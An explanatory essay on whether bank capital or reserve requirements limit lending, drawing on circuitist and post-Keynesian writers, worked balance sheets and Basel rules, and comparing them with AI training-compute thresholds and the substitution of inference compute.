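# Bank capital rules and AI compute thresholds: which limits bind, and whether AI developers should face risk-weighted obligations

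## What the comparison claims, and how to tell whether a rule binds

Bank regulation works largely through ratios. A bank must fund a minimum share of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, and in some countries it must also keep a minimum amount of money at the central bank, called reserves. Regulation of artificial intelligence has so far relied on the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Above a certain amount, the developer takes on legal duties. Critics in each field say that one of these rules is based on the wrong quantity, and the two criticisms look similar enough that people have begun to apply ideas from one field to the other. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), for example, proposes safety buffers for AI developers modeled on bank capital.

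The banking claim is that capital, not reserves, limits how much banks lend. A blog post, Heteconomist's *Banks are Capital Constrained, Not Reserve Constrained*, gives the usual reasoning. A bank that runs short of reserves after making a loan can borrow more, at a price, from another bank or the central bank. Loan losses, however, use up a bank's capital, and when the capital is gone the bank is insolvent. The post's full claim is that profitability and capital together constrain lending, but people tend to leave out profitability when they repeat the slogan. They should include it, because when a bank cannot find borrowers worth lending to, regulation is not what limits its lending.

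For AI, the comparison claims that a growing part of what systems can do comes from how people run them after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A finished model often does better when it reasons for longer or attempts a problem many times. A developer can build software around the model that gives it tools and a memory. Engineers can also compress abilities that once needed a data centre into a model small enough for consumer hardware. The laws that Ansari surveys count only the computation used in training. Ansari would still keep the thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, so the claim that training compute is the wrong thing to regulate goes further than Ansari does.

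### A bank's balance sheet before and after a loan

A balance sheet lists what a bank owns on one side and how the bank funded it on the other. Deposits, the balances in customers' accounts, are on the funding side because the bank owes that money to its customers. Reserves, which banks use to pay one another, are assets. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, describes them as in effect the banks' own current accounts at the central bank.

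A bank's capital is the money that shareholders put in plus the profits that the bank has kept, and it equals the bank's assets minus its debts. Capital is a source of funding, which the bank has already used to make loans and buy other assets. Farag and colleagues therefore warn against talking of "holding" capital, as bankers and journalists do, as if it were cash in a vault. Unlike deposits, capital does not have to be repaid, so losses fall on it first.

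Suppose a bank with 500 in loans lends another 100 to a firm, and the firm buys a machine from a seller who banks elsewhere.

| | Before the loan | After the loan | After the firm pays the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Loans | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| **Total assets** | **550** | **650** | **600** |
| Deposits | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| Borrowing from other banks or the central bank | 0 | 0 | 50 |
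| Capital | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total funding** | **550** | **650** | **600** |

In the middle column, the bank has recorded the firm's promise to repay as an asset of 100 and credited the firm's account with a deposit of 100. No other customer's balance goes down, so the firm has new money to spend. Economists describe this by saying that loans create deposits. McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), in *Money creation in the modern economy*, report that bank deposits made up 97 per cent of the money British households and companies held in December 2013, and that lending is the main source of those deposits.

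In the last column, the firm's deposit moves to the seller's bank, and the lending bank must transfer 100 of reserves to settle the payment. It has 50, so it borrows the other 50. A worked example in the Bundesbank's *The role of banks, non-banks and the central bank* (2017) follows a loan of 1,000 euros through the same steps. The Bundesbank explains that, under certain conditions, a bank can wait to obtain reserves until it knows from the payment how many it needs. In practice, banks forecast the need and take it into account when they lend, and a bank must offer good collateral to borrow from the central bank.

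Some assets are more likely to lose money than others, so regulators assign each class of asset a risk weight, expressed as a percentage. A bank multiplies each asset by its weight, and the sum is its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must have. If loans to firms have a weight of 100 per cent and reserves a weight of zero, the new loan raises the bank's risk-weighted assets from 500 to 600, and its capital, still 50, falls from 10 per cent of them to 8.3 per cent. Under a capital requirement of 8 per cent, risk-weighted assets could reach 625, so the bank could lend another 25 to firms. If the bank had instead lent the 100 as a mortgage with a weight of 50 per cent, risk-weighted assets would have risen only to 550 and the ratio would have been 9.1 per cent. The leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures, without risk weights, falls from 9.1 to 7.7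 per cent with either loan.

A default lowers the same ratio by reducing the bank's capital. If the bank has to write off 20 of its 600 in loans, its capital also falls by 20, to 30, and the ratio falls to 5.2 per cent.

Only the loan changed the risk-weighted capital ratio, and only the payment changed reserves. The banking claim rests on this accounting, but the accounting is not enough to settle it, because it doesn't show how hard reserves are to obtain or whether the bank wanted to lend more than 625 in the first place.

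### The circuitists

One school of economists, who call themselves circuitists, built monetary circuit theory around the middle column. *Modern post-Keynesian approaches* (Berr and Monvoisin, 2023) traces the theory to Bernard Schmitt, who began publishing on the subject in 1960, and to French seminars of the 1970s and 1980s, where Alain Parguez and Frédéric Poulon were among the leading figures. The Italian branch formed around Augusto Graziani (1933–2014). He argued that firms dominate a capitalist economy because they have privileged access to bank credit, and he called the credit that starts production "initial finance" (Bellofiore and Veronese Passarella, 2016, *Introduction*).

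The circuit in the name is the path of a sum of money from loan to repayment. Suppose that all banks act as one and that the firm spends its 100 on wages instead of a machine. The workers buy 80 of goods from the firm, put 10 into securities that the firm issues, and leave 10 in their accounts. The firm uses the 90 it has recovered to repay the bank, which cancels the deposit against the debt, so that 90 of money ceases to exist. The 10 left in the workers' accounts matches the 10 that the firm still owes. In this picture, saving determines only how much of the loan stays outstanding and does not supply the money for it.

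Circuitists disagree about details. Schmitt, for example, held that bank credit becomes money only when it pays for labour. Circuitists are also less uniform on reserves than the slogan suggests. *Circuitism*, a critical account on sovereignmoney.site, quotes Graziani tying banks' capacity to lend to the reserve ratio. But one can accept the two bookkeeping entries without being a circuitist. The Bank of England and the Bundesbank, neither of which is heterodox, both describe lending in the same way.

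### Training compute, and three kinds of rule

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two because FLOP describes a training run and FLOPS describes a machine. A cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOPS needs about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute excludes inference compute, which is the computation a model uses later to answer questions or carry out tasks.

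Regulators had practical reasons to start with training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that compute is easy to quantify and detect, that people can be denied access to it, and that few companies make the chips. For some years, training compute also predicted a model's capabilities fairly well.

Discussions of AI policy often confuse compute thresholds with compute caps. A compute threshold triggers obligations for developers who exceed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value, so that whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer may train with ten times that amount as long as it meets the obligations. A compute cap is a limit that no developer may exceed, whatever precautions it takes. Authors don't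 always use the word "threshold" in keeping with this distinction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses it for something much closer to a cap, since crossing one of its thresholds would trigger a pause in development.

Farag and colleagues observe that bank regulation typically takes the form of a ratio of a bank's financial resources to some measure of its activities. Such a ratio doesn't cap a bank's size, because a bank that doubles its capital may double its risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls short can raise capital or cut the amount or riskiness of its assets. The AI counterpart would be a compute-share rule. If a law required developers to spend a tenth of their compute on safety testing, a developer whose compute grew tenfold would have to devote ten times as much compute to testing, without any change to the law. A fixed cap or threshold goes out of date as methods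 improve, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the figure.

Reserve and capital requirements are both ratios, so every additional loan uses up some of the room they leave. A compute threshold leaves no such room, which weakens the comparison. Once a developer is well past it, the threshold itself gives the developer no reason to train less, so any restraint has to come from the duties that apply above the threshold.

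### Binding rules and shadow prices

A rule binds if loosening it would change what the regulated party does. A speed limit of 120 does not bind a lorry that can manage only 90. Most cases are less clear than the lorry, and for those it helps to have a measure of how hard a rule binds. Economists use the shadow price: the gain to the regulated party if the regulator loosens the rule by one unit. Write $V(L)$ for the most that the party can earn when the limit stands at $L$. The shadow price is the slope of that function,

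$$\lambda = \frac{dV}{dL},$$

and it is zero whenever the party would leave part of the limit unused anyway.

The bank in the earlier example has 50 of capital and a requirement of 8 per cent. The remaining figures are invented. Customers want to borrow 800 in total at current interest rates, and the bank earns 1 a year on every 100 it lends, after deposit interest, expected losses and running costs. It would like to lend the full 800, but the requirement limits it to 625. If the regulator excused it from one unit of required capital, it could lend another 12.5 and earn another 0.125 a year, which is the shadow price of the requirement. If customers wanted to borrow only 580, under the same rule and with the same capital, the bank would lend 580, which is below the limit of 625, and the shadow price would be zero.

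The shadow price measures what the rule costs the party that obeys it, not what the public gains. A rule may be expensive to obey and achieve nothing, which matters a good deal for compute.

### Four checks

Nobody outside a bank or an AI company can observe a shadow price directly. Four questions get at it from different sides.

**Is the regulated party near the limit?** Reported figures often answer this, but a bank that fears falling below 8 per cent may deliberately stay at 9, so the requirement can restrain a bank that is still above it. Nearness means something different for a compute threshold, which a developer can cross if it accepts the duties that follow. Suppose those duties would cost a developer 5, and the last part of its training, which would take it over the threshold, is worth 2. The developer stops just short. Another developer whose plans go far beyond the threshold accepts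 the cost and trains exactly as it intended. A cluster of models slightly below a threshold would therefore suggest that the threshold affects behaviour, though only for developers who were already close to it.

**Can the party get more of the limited resource on demand?** Suppose the bank in the table also faces a reserve requirement of 10 per cent of deposits. Before the loan it has 50 of reserves against 500 of deposits, exactly the minimum, and the loan raises the requirement to 60. Modern central banks are, in the words of a 2015 Bank of England paper quoted by Heteconomist, "committed to supplying as many reserves (and cash) as banks demand" at the going interest rate, so the bank can borrow the extra 10. If each 100 of borrowed reserves costs the bank 0.5 a year more than it earns on them, the extra 10 costs 0.05 a year, and the loan brings in 1. The bank therefore makes the loan,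 and the requirement does not bind even though the bank started at the limit.

The example also puts an upper bound on the shadow price of the reserve rule. A bank would pay no more to escape the rule than it costs to buy the required reserves, so the shadow price cannot exceed 0.005 per unit, compared with 0.125 for the capital rule. The reserve rule still has some effect, because it works like a small tax on lending and may mean that a loan that was barely worth making no longer is. The bank can also raise capital by selling shares, and it will do so and keep growing if investors will provide the capital for less than 12.5 percentage points above what it pays depositors. "Capital constrained, not reserve constrained" is therefore shorthand for a large difference in price between capital and reserves.

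Compute is more like capital than reserves on this test. A developer can buy or rent more chips, but no institution will supply as many as it wants at a fixed price. The small number of chip makers is one reason regulators first became interested in compute.

**Can the party reach the same end with something else?** Compute looks much weaker on this test. Ansari describes a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it samples many answers or reasons for longer. Ansari presents these figures as a possibility, not a measurement, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish its size. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* supports the same conclusion. It cites a ratio of training to inference compute of roughly 1 to 4, predicts that inference's share will grow, and notes that the further training a model needs to use inference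 compute well can take very little compute.

A cap on training compute can bind without preventing the capability it was meant to limit, if the developer can substitute inference compute. Suppose one more unit of training compute costs 1 and would give the developer capability worth 5 to it. If the developer has no way around the cap, it would gain 4 from permission to use that unit, so the cap's shadow price is 4. Now suppose 3 units of inference compute, also at 1 each, would provide the same capability. The developer buys them and gets the capability that worried the regulator. Permission to train with one more unit would now save it 3 and cost it 1, so the shadow price falls to 2. The cap still binds by the definition above, because the developer spends its money differently as a result and would lobby to have the cap raised.

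A rule can therefore fail in two ways that need different fixes, though people who compare compute thresholds with reserve requirements tend to treat them as one. If the banking claim is right, a reserve requirement fails because the central bank supplies reserves to any bank that asks. The regulator would have to restrict that supply or base the rule on something scarcer. A cap on training compute fails because developers can substitute something else for it, and making training compute scarcer only gives them more reason to do so. That rule needs a broader measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends counting inference in any measure of what a model can do.

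Substitution can serve a rule's purpose rather than evade it. A bank that meets its capital requirement by moving from risky loans to safe ones is doing what regulators hoped for when they set the risk weights. A substitute defeats a rule if it carries the same danger as what it replaces.

**Does behaviour change when the rule changes?** This check uses observed behaviour, whereas the others give reasons to expect that a rule binds or doesn't. The best evidence comes from a change that applied to some banks or developers but not to otherwise similar ones, because regulators seldom change rules at random. For example, if an authority raises capital requirements during a lending boom, lending may keep rising even if the requirement binds.

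The check should also measure what the rule exists to control. For a bank, that is the amount and riskiness of its lending. For an AI developer, it is what its systems can do and what harm follows. A cap on training compute will almost certainly reduce training compute if anyone was above the cap, but that reduction is little evidence that the rule succeeded. There is not much history to go on for compute. The United States revoked an executive order with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the kind of loosening this check needs. But the order had only required developers to report, and a company that no longer has to file a report has little reason to train a different model.

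## Do reserve requirements limit bank lending?

Most central banks now fix an interest rate rather than the quantity of reserves, so reserve requirements don't limit bank lending in the way economics students have long been taught. The textbook account assumes that the central bank fixes the quantity of reserves and the law sets the share of deposits banks must keep as reserves. Under those conditions, the two numbers do determine how much banks can lend.

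### The textbook multiplier

Sovereign Money's *Multiplier model*, a chapter by advocates of monetary reform, traces the idea to work that Phillips published in 1920. Macmillan's *The Role of Banks in the Monetary System*, part of an economics textbook, explains it with an imaginary Firstbank, which has 1,000 dollars of deposits, keeps 200 as reserves and lends the other 800. Suppose that the 1,000 came in as cash. The borrower spends the 800, and the seller deposits it at another bank, which keeps 160 and lends 640. The next bank keeps 128 of that and lends 512. Each new deposit is four-fifths of the one before, so total deposits approach

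$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{1{,}000}{1 - 0.8} = 5{,}000.$$

By then all of the original 1,000 is in the banks as reserves, exactly a fifth of their deposits, and nobody can lend any more. For a quantity of reserves $R$ and a required ratio $r$, the most that deposits $D$ can reach is

$$D = \frac{R}{r}.$$

The money multiplier is $1/r$, where $r$ is the reserve ratio. It is 5 at a ratio of 20 per cent, 10 at 10 per cent and 100 at 1 per cent.

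In a 1963 essay, reprinted in L'economista mascherato's *Financial Markets and Economic Activity* (2019), the economist James Tobin summarised the lesson as "simply divide the available supply of bank reserves by the required reserve ratio". He admitted that this was a caricature, but only slightly. *On the Money Creation Approach to Banking* (Gersbach and Faure, 2016) summarises Tobin's own view, which was that banks face natural economic limits on how much money they can create. At some point they run out of borrowers worth lending to.

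The formula also has to allow for cash. If the public holds $c$ of cash for each unit of deposits, the monetary base must supply both cash and reserves, and the multiplier becomes $(1+c)/(c+r)$. With a reserve ratio of 20 per cent and cash equal to 10 per cent of deposits, it drops from 5 to about 3.7. Cavalieri (1996), in *On the theoretic status of the supply of money*, points out that the central bank can regulate the base and the minimum ratio but not the public's choice between cash and deposits. Its control of the money supply would therefore be loose even if the rest of the model were right.

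Even loose control would limit lending somewhat. The more serious problem is that the equation doesn't show whether reserves or deposits change first. It can also be written as $R = rD$, which gives the reserves that banks will need once they have made their loans. *Credit, money and central banks* (Lavoie, 2022), a textbook chapter from the post-Keynesian school, which includes the circuitists, calls the first reading the "multiplier" and the second the "divisor". Sovereign Money accepts that the multiplier would describe reality if the central bank kept the monetary base constant.

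### Lending when the central bank sets an interest rate

Suppose the central bank wants banks to lend reserves to one another overnight at 4 per cent, the reserve requirement is 1 per cent of deposits, and every bank has exactly the reserves it needs.

1. A bank lends 100 to a firm, which pays a supplier at another bank. As in the earlier balance sheet, the payment leaves the lending bank short of reserves, here by 100.
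2. The supplier's bank has gained 100 of deposits and 100 of reserves. It needs only 1 of those reserves to meet the requirement, so it lends the other 99 back overnight.
3. The lending bank still needs 1. No other bank has any to spare, and its bids start to push the overnight rate above 4 per cent.
4. The central bank supplies the missing 1, either by lending it against collateral or by buying a security, and the rate returns to 4 per cent.

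Loans and deposits have each risen by 100, and reserves by 1. The requirement determined how many reserves the central bank had to add but did not stop the loan.

The central bank could refuse to supply the reserves, but it would then miss its target for the overnight rate. As Heteconomist explains, tax payments drain reserves from the banks and government spending adds them, so the central bank has to offset these flows to keep the rate on target. Refusing would also come too late to prevent the loan, because a bank can't quickly shed deposits it has already created. A shortage of reserves therefore mostly makes the overnight rate jump.

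The central bank can still restrain lending by raising the price of reserves, even in a country with no reserve requirement. If it raises its rate from 4 to 6 per cent, banks charge more for loans and fewer people borrow. For this reason, McLeay, Radia and Thomas, in their 2014 account for the Bank of England, treat monetary policy as the ultimate limit on money creation.

### What the requirement costs a bank

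The bank must still pay for the extra reserves. If $i$ is the policy rate and $i_R$ is the interest that the central bank pays on required reserves, each unit of deposits costs the bank

$$r\,(i - i_R)$$

a year. At a requirement of 1 per cent and a rate of 4 per cent, 100 of new deposits require 1 of reserves, which costs 0.04 a year if the central bank pays nothing on it.

| Reserve requirement | Policy rate | Interest on required reserves | Yearly cost per 100 of deposits |
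|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 4% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 4% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 21% | 15% | 0% | 3.15 |

The second row is close to what euro-area banks faced from September 2023 to June 2024, when the European Central Bank paid 4 per cent on ordinary overnight deposits and nothing on required reserves. The last row uses Brazil's terms for demand deposits in 2025. For a bank that would otherwise make a profit of 1 a year on every 100 it lends, the second row's cost of 0.04 is small, but the last row's cost of 3.15 is more than three times its profit, so it would lose money unless it could pass the cost on to borrowers or depositors.

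How much this tax matters therefore depends on the rate. If the requirement applies to current accounts but not to bonds, banks can also avoid part of the tax by funding more of their lending with bonds.

### Evidence from countries with low or no requirements

A 2010 International Monetary Fund survey of 121 central banks found nine countries with no reserve requirement, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Mexico (analysed in Gray 2011; cited by Gersbach and Faure). The simple multiplier is infinite when the required ratio is zero, but lending in those countries is finite. The formula may still hold if it uses the ratio of reserves that banks choose to keep for settling payments, but then the legal requirement doesn't set the limit.

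Carpenter and Demiralp (2012), as Gersbach and Faure report, found that US banks' reserve balances at the Federal Reserve grew at least fiftyfold between July 2007 and December 2008, while no measure of money grew nearly as much. The fiftyfold figure makes the critics' case look a little stronger than it is, because US banks had started with very few reserves. The whole monetary base, including cash, only about doubled, but the money supply didn't double either.

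Something similar happened in Europe. Sovereign Money reports that before the financial crisis, euro-area banks needed about 3 to 4 euros of central-bank money for every 100 euros of demand deposits, including 2 euros of required reserves. By 2012 the figure was above 12 euros. The Deutsche Bundesbank attributes the sharp rise in reserves to the central bank's policy, which included lending banks as much as they asked for at a fixed rate.

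These episodes are good evidence against a stable multiplier, but weaker evidence about what a requirement does when reserves are scarce, since banks with a large surplus are far above the minimum. A change in the requirement itself is a better test. The European Central Bank made one in January 2012, when it halved the ratio from 2 to 1 per cent and so doubled the textbook multiplier from 50 to 100. Lending to euro-area firms and households shrank over the following year. The region was in a debt crisis, with weak demand and damaged banks, so the episode can't show that requirements never bind, but it makes it hard to believe that the old ratio was limiting lending.

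The American abolition of reserve requirements is a weak test of whether they limit lending. The Federal Reserve cut its requirement to zero in March 2020, from a top rate of 10 per cent on current accounts and similar deposits. Business lending jumped that month, but firms were drawing on existing credit lines because of the pandemic, and banks already held far more reserves than required. The cut does show that the Federal Reserve no longer needed the requirement to control interest rates.

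The Bank of England's 2014 account describes the central bank's own operations, so few sources are better on how the Bank supplies reserves. It is a less reliable guide to countries whose central banks operate differently, and reserve requirements remain common. In the 2010 survey, 112 of the 121 central banks had them. The euro area still has a 1 per cent requirement, Switzerland raised its ratio from 2.5 to 4 per cent in 2024, and India, China, Turkey and Brazil also have requirements.

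### China, Turkey and Brazil

Some of these central banks change the ratio to speed up or slow down credit. They are unlikely to have all misunderstood their own banking systems, so the ratio probably does affect lending there.

China's central bank raised the reserve requirement for large banks from 7.5 per cent in mid-2006 to 21.5 per cent in mid-2011. In those years it was buying dollars to hold down the yuan and paying for them with newly created reserves. Banks therefore received reserves before making any loans that might have needed them, and the higher requirement locked those reserves up. This is much closer to the textbook account than the four steps above, and here a requirement can plausibly restrain lending. How much it did so is harder to say, because the authorities also gave banks direct guidance on how much to lend. The central bank still cuts the requirement to free up reserves,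 and it said that a cut of half a percentage point in May 2025 would release about a trillion yuan.

In late 2010, Turkey's central bank wanted to slow lending without raising interest rates, because higher rates would have attracted more foreign money. It stopped paying interest on required reserves and raised the reserve ratios, while lowering its policy rate. Banks then needed more reserves, but the central bank lent them much of what they needed through one-week loans at the policy rate. Credit continued to grow quickly in the first half of 2011. The policy may still have had some effect, because a bank that has replaced customers' deposits with one-week loans has less secure funding and may lend more cautiously.

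Brazil released required reserves in late 2008, when credit markets had seized up, and raised its reserve ratios in December 2010 to cool a lending boom. The table suggests that the tax alone could affect lending at Brazilian interest rates, although it falls on demand deposits and banks there can fund themselves in other ways.

Whether reserves constrain bank lending depends on how the central bank operates. The claim that they don't fits Britain, Canada and the euro area well, but fits China in 2008 poorly. Where reserve ratios and interest rates are both high, a requirement can also discourage lending even if banks can get all the reserves they want.

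### How freely do central banks supply reserves?

Post-Keynesians agree that the demand for loans drives the supply of money, but they have argued about how willingly central banks accommodate that demand. Basil Moore's 1988 book divided economists into horizontalists and verticalists, named for how they draw the money supply on a graph with the quantity of money on the horizontal axis and the interest rate on the vertical axis. Verticalists draw a vertical line because they think the central bank fixes the quantity, while horizontalists draw a flat one because they think it supplies whatever banks need at its chosen rate. Cavalieri's *Monetary Circuit* places Nicholas Kaldor and Wynne Godley with Moore in the horizontalist camp. Lavoie quotes Godley comparing governments that try to control the money stock to a gardener who tries to direct a hosepipe by grabbing the jet of water.

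Robert Pollin objected in 1991 that this view overstated how readily central banks supply reserves. In his "structuralist" account, which Thomas Palley and others developed, a central bank can hold reserves back, and lending continues mainly because banks find ways to manage with fewer of them. Suppose current accounts carry a 10 per cent reserve requirement and savings certificates carry none. If a bank persuades a customer to move 100 from a current account to a savings certificate, it frees 10 of reserves, enough to support 100 of new current-account deposits. But it has to offer the customer a better rate, so credit becomes more expensive as lending grows, and the supply curve slopes upward.

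In both Pollin's and Moore's accounts, banks can keep lending when they reach the reserve requirement, so the dispute between them gives the money multiplier little support. Pollin's banks get around the requirement, while Moore's borrow the reserves they need to meet it. The two disagree about how much the requirement costs banks. If Pollin is right, it can cost more than the formula $r(i - i_R)$ implies, at least when the central bank does not readily supply reserves.

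Lavoie, who sides with the horizontalists, thinks the argument is mostly settled because central banks now announce their interest-rate targets. That seems right for the central banks that do so, but the older record is less clear. From 1979 to 1982 the Federal Reserve set targets for a measure of reserves and let the overnight rate move, at times to nearly 20 per cent. It seems to have chosen the quantity of reserves and accepted whatever interest rate followed. Yet Paul Tucker of the Bank of England, whom Lavoie also quotes, said in 2004 that the monetary authorities of that era had "sought to hide the fact that they were setting rates".

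Collateral limits borrowing from the central bank more durably than reluctance does. Gersbach and Faure show in a theoretical model that a reserve requirement, combined with a rule that the central bank lends less than the value of the collateral, can have the same effect on money creation as a minimum ratio of capital to assets. For example, a hypothetical bank with 600 in loans must hold reserves equal to 10 per cent of its deposits and has to borrow all of those reserves from the central bank. If the central bank lends only 9.5 for every 100 of loans pledged, the bank can borrow 57, which supports 570 of deposits. If it has no other funding, it must fund the remaining 30 of its loans with capital, equal to 5 per cent of its loans.

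This result blurs the line between the two kinds of rule, but it holds only if the central bank lends very little against a bank's loans. If the central bank lent 50 for every 100 of loans, the bank could borrow 300, enough to support 3,000 of deposits, and the limit would disappear. With a 1 per cent requirement, the limit would apply only if the central bank lent less than 1 for every 100 of loans.

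### What the circuitists wrote

One encyclopedia summary of monetary circuit theory says that circuitists reject the reserve multiplier and derive a multiplier from capital ratios instead. For the claim about capital, it cites a general web page on the money multiplier and no circuitist. That claim also fits the dates poorly, because circuit theory took shape between 1960 and the 1980s, and the first international agreement on risk-weighted capital came only in 1988.

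The critic at sovereignmoney.site makes nearly the opposite complaint. The critic quotes a 1990 passage on reserve ratios in which Graziani wrote that the banking system's "credit potential" depends on "the monetary base, the reserve ratio", which looks to the critic like the old multiplier. The quotation stops in the middle of a list, so Graziani may have named other factors. The critic also says Graziani endorsed Keynes's remark that banks can safely create any amount of money as long as they "move forward in step". If all banks expand together, their payments to one another roughly cancel out, and none loses many reserves. The critic concludes that Graziani was unclear about whether banks or the central bank take the lead.

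The passage is deliberate and belongs to Graziani's main work. The 1990 text is a reprint of *The Theory of the Monetary Circuit* (1989), which Graziani describes in *The Monetary Theory of Production* (2003) as a first presentation of the book's ideas.

Graziani (2003) argues in the chapter *The creation of bank money* that loans create deposits, not the reverse. This argument is about where deposits come from. It doesn't involve reserve or capital ratios, and it doesn't settle how much banks can lend.

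A later chapter, *Implications for monetary policy* (Graziani, 2003), offers a way to reconcile the two passages that trouble the critic. Graziani observes there that the money stock becomes endogenous, meaning that the model determines it, once the model includes a rule for how the monetary authorities behave. If the authorities fix the monetary base, the base and the reserve ratio limit credit, as in the 1989 sentence. If they supply reserves at a set interest rate, neither limits credit. Graziani may have meant the 1989 sentence to apply only when the authorities fix the base, though the quoted fragment is too short to prove it.

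Figuera (2016), in *Una nota sui contributi di Augusto Graziani e di Paolo Sylos Labini*, argues that Graziani considered the money supply fully endogenous, which leaves little room for outside control, while Sylos Labini considered it partly exogenous. Cavalieri, who debated the point with Graziani in print, read him the same way and thought the position far too narrow. Lavoie counts the French circuitists among the early horizontalists.

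Capital rules do come up in later work that builds on Graziani. *Graziani's seminal contribution to banking theory* (Sissoko, 2024) criticises Basel III, the current international standard, for giving an unsecured business loan a risk weight of 100 per cent when a loan secured by government bonds can have a weight of zero. Sissoko argues that such weights discourage the short-term, unsecured lending that firms need while they produce, which Graziani considered essential. Sissoko is criticising how capital rules steer credit, not proposing that capital replaces reserves as the base of a multiplier. The circuitists are good authority for the view that loans create deposits, and most of them for the view that reserves follow, but the claim that capital is what limits lending needs evidence from elsewhere.

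## How capital requirements limit bank lending

A bank's capital, the required ratio and the risk weights on its assets together determine the most it can lend. Write $K$ for capital, $k$ for the required ratio, $A$ for total assets and $w$ for their average risk weight. Risk-weighted assets are then $wA$, and since capital must be at least $k$ times that amount,

$$A_{\max} = \frac{K}{k\,w}.$$

A bank with capital of 10 that must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets can have 100 of corporate loans at a risk weight of 100 per cent. If it holds only mortgages at a weight of 35 per cent, it can have about 286, because each unit of mortgages requires 0.035 of capital and 10 divided by 0.035 is 285.7.

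The formula resembles the money multiplier, with capital in place of reserves. But the bank has considerable choice over $w$, and no central bank supplies $K$ on demand.

### When the leverage ratio takes over

Under this formula alone, a bank that bought only government bonds with a weight of zero could grow forever. Regulators therefore also set a minimum leverage ratio, $\ell$, which limits total assets to $K/\ell$ whatever they consist of. (The actual rule also counts some commitments that are not on the balance sheet.) At 3 per cent, capital of 10 allows 333 of assets. The bank has to obey both rules, so the lower limit is the one that matters, and the two limits are equal when

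$$w = \frac{\ell}{k} = \frac{3\%}{10\%} = 30\%.$$

| Average risk weight | Most assets under the 10% capital requirement | Most assets under the 3% leverage ratio | Rule with the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 333 | Capital requirement |
| 50% | 200 | 333 | Capital requirement |
| 35% | 286 | 333 | Capital requirement |
| 30% | 333 | 333 | Both |
| 20% | 500 | 333 | Leverage ratio |

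The rule that binds affects which assets a bank wants to own. The bank in the last row has 333 of assets but only 67 of risk-weighted assets, so it could swap 33 of government bonds for corporate loans without needing more capital. Adding 10 of government bonds to its total assets, however, would require another 0.3 of capital, even though the bonds have a risk weight of zero. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, acknowledges in *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025) that a leverage ratio stricter than the risk-based rules may discourage banks from low-risk business, such as trading US government bonds (Treasury securities).

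Reserves usually count towards the leverage ratio too, so if a bank at its limit of 333 borrows 20 of reserves from the central bank and keeps them, it has to shed 20 of other assets. Li (2024), in *A balance sheet analysis of monetary policy effects on banks*, finds that central-bank loans can reduce a bank's capacity to lend for this reason, whereas central-bank purchases of the bank's Treasury securities swap one asset for another and leave that capacity unchanged. In the textbook multiplier, by contrast, extra reserves always allow more lending.

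### Why a bank can't lend its way to more capital

When a bank makes a loan, it creates a matching deposit, which is a debt of the bank. The loan therefore adds equally to the bank's assets and debts, and creates none of the capital that the rule requires.

A bank might try to get around this by lending 25 to an investor who spends it on the bank's new shares. Its books would then show 25 of extra capital, but if the investor defaulted, the bank would lose the same 25. The international rules don't count shares as capital if the bank financed their purchase.

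Lending adds to capital slowly, through profit. When a borrower pays 5 in interest, the bank takes 5 off the borrower's deposit while the loan stays the same size, so the bank owes less and its capital rises by 5. Interest paid to depositors has the opposite effect. Whatever is left after running costs, defaults, taxes and dividends is new capital.

Suppose the bank with 100 of corporate loans has to write off 2 of them. Its capital falls to 8 against 98 of loans, a ratio of 8.2 per cent, and it is 1.8 short of what it needs. It has several ways to get back to 10 per cent:

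- It can retain profit. If it earns 1 a year and pays no dividend, this takes almost two years.
- It can issue 1.8 of new shares. This is quick, but after a loss the shares may sell for little, and the existing owners give up part of the bank cheaply.
- It can lend less. If borrowers repay 18 and the bank makes no new loans, it has 80 of loans and 8 of capital.
- It can move about 28 from corporate loans into mortgages, because each unit it moves lowers risk-weighted assets by 0.65.
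- It can sell 18 of loans to another investor at full value.

A bank that relies on shrinking alone therefore cuts its lending by ten times its capital shortfall. Selling loans harms borrowers less because someone else then funds them, but the amount the bank has to sell depends on the price. If buyers pay only 95 for every 100 of loans, each sale of 100 lowers the bank's required capital by 10 but loses it 5 of capital, so it has to sell 36 of loans instead of 18. At a price of 90, the loss equals the reduction in required capital, and the bank can sell all its loans without getting back to 10 per cent. Prices can fall that far when many banks try to sell at once.

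### The Basel rules at the end of 2026

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees international standards that each country writes into its own law. Under Basel III, a bank's capital must be at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. At least 4.5 of those 8 percentage points must be common equity, mainly ordinary shares and retained profit. The rest can include certain bonds whose holders take losses before depositors do, so regulatory capital is a little broader than owners' money.

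Buffers come on top of the minimum. A capital conservation buffer of 2.5 per cent brings the total to 10.5 per cent, close to the 10 per cent in the example. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer can keep lending but must limit dividends and bonuses. National authorities can add a countercyclical buffer, normally of up to 2.5 per cent, which they are meant to raise in credit booms and release in downturns. The banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system also face a surcharge. The basic leverage ratio is 3 per cent, with an addition for those banks.

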